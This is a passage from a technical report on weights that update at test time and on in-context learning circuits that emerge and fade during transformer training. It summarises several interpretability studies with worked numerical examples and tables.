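### Models that update weights while reading

Test-time training builds this kind of learning into the model's use. Some of the weights, W, change as the model reads, while the rest stay fixed and determine how W learns. In a simple version, W learns to turn a key k into a value v by taking a gradient step for each pair:

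W ← W − η(Wk − v)k

Suppose k is always 1 and η is 0.5. If an old task has taken W to 2 and the new task's correct value is −2, successive examples move W to 0, −1 and −1.5. The old task's influence halves with each new example, so 0.1% remains after ten. With the equal averaging described earlier, 67% of the old task's influence would remain after ten new examples if they followed 20 old ones. A model that learns like this could recover from a switch much faster than one that averages equally, but it would have more to relearn if the old task returned.

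The learning rate sets this trade-off. With η = 0.05, about 60% of the old value would remain after ten new examples. *Nested Learning* applies a related idea to whole models. Rød and colleagues describe it as treating a model as inner and outer learners that change on different timescales. A fast learner can adapt to the current task while a slower one retains what has been useful over a longer period.

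What the model learned survives the prompt only if the software saves W. The next conversation then starts with that learning, even though the text and cache are gone. If the software resets W for each conversation, the model starts afresh, like an ordinary transformer.

Saved weights make selective forgetting difficult. Each update to W depends on the result of the previous one, so removing one example exactly would generally require repeating all the later updates. *Memory as a cache* instead proposes storing each block of text independently. Deleting a block then takes work proportional to its length and leaves exactly the memory the model would have had if it had never read that block.

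## Circuits that appear and vanish during training

So far, this report has mostly used "temporary" to describe activations. A circuit can also be temporary in the weights, when training builds it, the model uses it for a while, and further training replaces it. Users of the finished model never see this happen, but it limits what their prompts can do, because a prompt can only activate circuits that training has kept.

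### In-context learning that rises and fades

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on a task with two solutions. Each training sequence contained eight labelled images of handwritten characters and a ninth image to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the model could find a match and copy its label. Each of the 1,600 characters also kept the same label throughout training, so the model could instead memorise the labels and ignore the context.

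The test for in-context learning used labels of 0 or 1 that were reassigned to the characters at random in every sequence, which made the memorised labels useless. The test for memory left the ninth image's character out of the context. In a 12-layer model, in-context learning appeared and later disappeared, while accuracy on the memory test rose slowly. The training loss fell throughout, so a developer watching only the loss would have missed the change. An earlier study of the same setting had stopped after 500,000 training steps, before in-context learning peaked, whereas most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps.

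Adding layers did not reliably prevent the decline. With more characters, in-context learning peaked higher and faded more slowly. It also peaked much later when a few characters were common and most were rare, as with words in a language, but it never appeared when the imbalance was extreme.

L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, stopped the decline over the training lengths they tested, as long as the penalty was not too strong. Some of the memorised knowledge then faded instead. They infer that the in-context circuit needs smaller weights than the memorised labels do. Penalising only the MLPs or only the image encoder also helped, but penalising only the attention layers did not. This fits the idea that the two strategies compete and that the labels are mostly stored outside attention.

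### The strategy that took over

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the effect in a two-layer transformer without MLPs, which is easier to analyse. Each sequence had two labelled images and a query, drawn from 12,800 classes of characters.

The strategy that replaced in-context learning was not pure memory. The model barely beat chance when the correct label was missing from the context, but did well when the label was there, even beside the wrong image. They call this context-constrained in-weights learning, and "hybrid strategy" will do here. Suppose training always gives character X the label 24 and Y the label 25. For the query X, the strategies would answer as follows:

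| Context | In-context learning | Hybrid strategy | Pure memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| X 24, Y 25 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| X 25, Y 24 | 25 | 24 | 24 |
| Z 24, Y 25 | No match | 24 | 24 |
| Z 26, Y 25 | No match | No match | 24 |

The second row shows which strategy dominates. The model first followed the swapped labels and later ignored them. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences.

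In-context learning uses the induction circuit, in which first-layer heads attend from each label to the image before it. Under the hybrid strategy, the first-layer heads instead attend from each label to itself. The second-layer heads then match the query to the label it was paired with during training and copy that label.

The second layer hardly had to change. When Singh and colleagues combined the first layer from each checkpoint with the final second layer, the network behaved almost as it originally had at every stage after the initial plateau. When they instead fixed the first layer at one checkpoint and let the second layer develop normally, the behaviour stopped changing. The network therefore used the same "induction heads" for both strategies.

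### How the eventual winner helps its rival

It seems odd that training would build in-context learning only to abandon it. The experiments suggest that the hybrid strategy, which wins in the end, helps its rival to form:

1. In-context learning needs working parts in both layers. When the labels were random in every sequence, so that only in-context learning could work, the network stayed on a long plateau because each part was of little use without the other.
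2. Fixed labels make the hybrid strategy possible, and this gives the second layer a reason to start attending to labels and copying them.
3. Once the second layer can do this, in-context learning lacks only the previous-token heads in the first layer, which form quickly.
4. The hybrid strategy also needs an association for each of the 12,800 classes. These take longer to learn, so in-context learning takes the lead.
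5. In-context learning has to match two different drawings of the same character, whereas the hybrid strategy matches each drawing to a fixed label. As the associations improve, the hybrid strategy achieves a lower loss and the first-layer heads change roles.

To test the second and third steps, the researchers froze the second layer and output weights from the end of ordinary training and trained the rest of a network on random labels, which it learned quickly. Because those weights had supported in-context learning earlier in training, the researchers repeated the test with weights from a network trained only on data suited to the hybrid strategy. Weights taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training still allowed in-context learning to form, but earlier and later ones did not, so the help comes from a partly formed hybrid strategy. Once the hybrid strategy was complete,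 switching to data that permitted both strategies no longer produced in-context learning.

It is less clear how much in-context learning helps the hybrid strategy in return, since a one-layer model can learn that strategy without in-context learning.

Singh and colleagues also give a small mathematical model of the process. With single numbers in place of their vectors, its loss is

L = ((1 − abc)² + μ)(1 − dbc)² + αa²d²

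Here a is the first layer's in-context role, d is its hybrid role, and b and c are the shared parts in the second layer. The constant μ represents the error that in-context learning cannot remove, and α penalises having both roles at once. In the original model, d is a longer vector than the others, which makes it slower to learn. Take μ = α = 0.1, and suppose training has already brought b and c to 1:

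| State | a | d | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Hybrid strategy | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When the model starts from in-context learning, the loss as a function of d is 0.1(1 − d)² + 0.1d², so d grows towards 0.5. The penalty then pushes a down, which lets d grow further, until a reaches 0 and d reaches 1. If μ is 0, in-context learning already has zero loss, so nothing displaces it.

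This suggested a way to make in-context learning last. They made the matching image in the context identical to the query, so the model no longer had to match different drawings. In-context learning then persisted in the two-layer model. It also showed no sign of declining in the 12-layer models, but that comparison is weaker because in-context learning had not completely faded in the ordinary 12-layer run.

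### Loss against complexity

Similar reversals occur in regression. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on a fixed set of M linear functions instead of a new function in every prompt. The model can then estimate the function from the examples by ridge regression, which works for any function, or work out which of the M known functions produced them. The memorising method averages the known functions, giving each the weight

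exp(−(sum of its squared errors on the examples) / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise, here 0.125. Suppose the known functions are y = x and y = 3x, and a prompt from the new function y = 2.4x begins with the pair (1, 2.4). The squared errors are 1.96 and 0.36, so almost all the weight goes to y = 3x and the estimated slope is about 3.0. Ridge regression gives 2.4/1.125, or 2.13, and after ten such pairs it gives 2.37. Memorising works better on the known functions because it needs fewer examples, but it cannot learn the new one.

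The fully trained models approximated the memorising method when trained on up to 128 functions, and ridge regression when trained on 362 or more. With 16 to 128 functions, they first moved toward ridge regression and then away from it, so their error on new functions fell and then rose.

Carroll and colleagues explain this with a result from Bayesian statistics. Given n samples, the preferred solution is roughly the one with the smallest value of

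n × loss + λ log n

where λ measures the solution's complexity. The loss term grows faster than the complexity term, so a simple but less accurate solution can lead at first and lose later. If memorising reduces the loss by 0.01 but increases λ by 20, it takes over after about 20,000 samples. If it reduces the loss by only 0.005, it needs about 43,000.

Carroll and colleagues estimated λ by measuring how much small changes to a trained model's weights raise the loss. As predicted, the memorising solution became more complex as M grew, and it became more complex than ridge regression around the point where transience began. But they could estimate λ only for fully trained models, and the estimates unexpectedly levelled off above 32 functions. The theory also describes Bayesian inference rather than gradient descent, and it implies that the memorising solution should always replace ridge regression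 eventually. Above the threshold this never happened, and they leave the reason open.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned a similar idea into numerical predictions. They let the log-odds of memorising over generalising after N training steps be

η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

ΔL is how much memorising lowers the loss, and ΔK is the penalty for its extra complexity. The complexity estimate comes from the size of the compressed code and data that each method needs, raised to a power β. The model's prediction should then be a weighted average of the two methods' predictions, with weight 1/(1 + e^(−η)) on memorising.

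In each setting, they fitted only α, β and γ to a set of training runs. The formula matched the transformers' predictions closely in regression (average R² of 0.97), classification and a task of drawing coloured balls from urns. It also predicts when memorising takes over, which happens at η = 0:

N = (ΔK / γΔL)^(1/(1−α))

If α is 0.5, doubling the ratio of ΔK to ΔL quadruples the time generalisation lasts. Adding tasks raises this ratio and so prolongs generalisation disproportionately, as the experiments confirmed. Models with wider MLPs memorised more readily, which corresponds to a smaller complexity penalty in the fit.

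Wurgaft and colleagues did not use the model's weights. A weighted average of the two methods could come from two circuits whose outputs the model adds, or from one circuit that implements something partway between the two methods, so we cannot tell from the fit which circuits are present.

### Two circuits for Markov chains

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* traces the circuits in a comparable setting. Each training sequence came from one of K ten-state Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. A two-layer transformer with MLPs had to predict the next state.

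Take the sequence A B A B A C A B A. A model that counts states gives A a probability of 5/9. One that counts transitions notes that B followed A three times out of four, and gives B 3/4. Either kind of count could also serve to recognise which of the K chains produced the sequence, after which the model would use that chain's memorised probabilities. This gives four strategies, and the network's course through them depended on K:

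| Number of chains | Course of training |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Counts states, then recognises the chain, first from states and gradually from transitions |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Counts states, then abruptly counts transitions, and eventually recognises the chain |
| Above about 7,000 | Counts states, then counts transitions and probably continues to do so |

The network counts transitions with a statistical induction head. To recognise a chain from transitions, it uses what the paper calls a task recognition head. The first attention layer and MLP turn each pair of neighbouring states into a vector λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ). The second attention layer averages these vectors:

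φ = (1/n) Σᵢ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

The second MLP then combines φ with the current state to produce the prediction. The first MLP has to encode the combination of states in each pair, rather than add a vector for the first state to one for the second. The repeating sequences ABAB and AABB are both half A and half B, so such sums would have the same average in both.

To test whether φ determines the prediction, the researchers replaced it with the φ from another chain's sequence. The model then used the other chain's transition probabilities. Linear probes suggested that φ represents how likely each known chain is, rather than the transition probabilities themselves.

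One can therefore say exactly what a prompt changes in each circuit:

| Circuit | Stays the same for every prompt | Changes with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical induction head | The rule for matching the current state to earlier ones, and the copying | Which positions the second attention layer reads, and the states it finds there |
| Task recognition head | The pair encoding, the nearly even averaging and the decoder | The average vector φ, along with the current state |

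The task recognition head is thus a fully traced example of a task vector set by the prompt and used by a trained circuit. A simplified version of the same design also handled new chains, not only memorised ones, when training included many chains and φ had about 100 dimensions, enough for all ten-by-ten transition probabilities.

### What sets the boundaries

The boundary at 94 chains seems to come from a race between circuits. Suppose the model's prediction is a mixture,

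p = ϑp₁ + (1 − ϑ)p₂

and that one circuit gives the correct state a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.4. Training then increases the first circuit's share ϑ. This strengthens the training signal that reaches the first circuit and weakens the signal for the second, so a small early lead can grow even if the second circuit would eventually have done better.

Several results support this explanation. With 94 chains, networks that differed only in their random starting weights either developed an induction head fairly early or not at all. Slowing only the learning of attention to the previous state roughly doubled the boundary. Speeding up memorisation, by giving the second MLP the identity of the current chain, raised the boundary tenfold. The slowing experiment changed neither the architecture nor the data, so the final loss and complexity of the two solutions cannot fully explain which one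 forms. In the accounts of Carroll and Wurgaft, complexity may partly be a proxy for how long a solution takes to learn.

Sequence length also affects the race. In a simplified model, the induction circuit starts to form because a chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it has just left, which nudges the first layer towards the previous state. The time the circuit takes to form grows as N/log N, where N is the sequence length, so going from 256 to 1,024 tokens would roughly triple it. This may be another reason induction heads emerge more slowly with longer contexts, although the formula does not cover more sophisticated training methods.

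The upper boundary is less certain because the researchers inferred it from how long generalisation lasted at lower values of K. This method gave about 7,000 chains, while extrapolating the share of chains memorised gave about 5,000. In the simplified version of the task recognition head, the limit depended mostly on the size of φ and the decoder. Removing one hidden layer from the decoder lowered the limit tenfold. This suggests that the network runs out of capacity to store chains. But Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks. Distinguishing a permanent limit from a very slow change would require much longer training.

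### Known and new tasks in one model

A model may also keep both abilities. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on biased dice, linear regression and Markov chains. With three known tasks, the activation at each token was close to the sum of a general average, a vector for the current token and a weighted mixture of three task vectors. The weights followed the probability of each task given the prompt. If the rolls so far made one die 80% likely and another 20%, the mixture would be about 80% the first die's vector and 20% the second's. When they replaced the mixture with a randomly chosen one, the predictions moved towards those the new weights implied.

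They then trained models with three common tasks and many rare ones. With enough rare tasks, the models could also handle new tasks, and did so in a part of the activation space nearly at right angles to the common tasks' vectors. Yan and colleagues suppressed each part and measured how much of the examples' benefit disappeared:

| Setting | Part suppressed | Benefit lost on common tasks | Benefit lost on new tasks |
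|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | Common-task vectors | 211% | 12% |
| Dice | New-task directions | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | Common-task vectors | 132% | 13% |
| Markov chains | New-task directions | 2% | 99.6% |
| Regression | Common-task vectors | 84% | −1% |
| Regression | New-task directions | 3% | 85% |

A loss above 100% means the model did worse than if the examples had not helped it at all. The researchers chose the new-task directions for their effect on rare tasks, so heavy damage to new tasks is not surprising. The same intervention spared the common tasks, which is better evidence of separate mechanisms.

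They also give a different reason why more tasks favour generalising. When they kept the data per rare task constant, the transition disappeared over the range they could test, whereas widening the model only delayed it. The cause in their models therefore seems to be a lack of data per task rather than a lack of capacity. This need not contradict the upper limit in the Markov study, since a model could run short of data to memorise tasks long before it ran short of capacity.

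Task vectors do not always form. When the hidden task was a string of matching brackets scattered among random tokens, the model tracked the whole bracket sequence so far, and its activations did not form a compact summary.

### What carries over to language models

Yan and colleagues looked for the same geometry in 12 pretrained language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. In all but one model, middle-layer activations on tasks such as antonyms and translation moved towards the task's vector as examples accumulated. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the weight on a persona's vector rose from 1/3 to 0.95 as the number of that persona's statements in the prompt increased from 0 to 128. Activations for unnatural variants of the word tasks were nearly at right angles to the known tasks' vectors. This result is weaker evidence, because three task vectors span only two of the thousands of dimensions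 in these models, and most directions are nearly at right angles to such a small subspace. They did not intervene in the pretrained models.

The finding that in-context learning disappears is harder to extend to large language models. The small models saw the same few thousand tasks or characters repeatedly, until memorising them became useful. Text contains a huge number of rare names, facts and phrases, and much of it can only be predicted from the context. In the 2023 experiments, many classes and uneven frequencies delayed the decline without preventing it. Singh and colleagues suggested that this could explain why nobody had yet documented the effect in large language models, and warned that training small models for longer and longer might make it appear.

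Changes of role seem more likely to carry over than complete losses. In Pythia, some heads with high induction scores later became function-vector heads, much as the second-layer heads here switched strategies. Fine-tuning is also worth studying because it often repeats a narrow set of tasks. The household and shopping agents that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned increasingly continued an old task after its description had changed. This may be a related shift from reading the context to relying on learned habits. A direct test would give successive checkpoints of a language model familiar words with swapped labels, as in the second row of the table of strategies, and check whether the model follows the prompt less as training continues. Exchanging layers between checkpoints would then help show whether the circuit had disappeared or changed roles.
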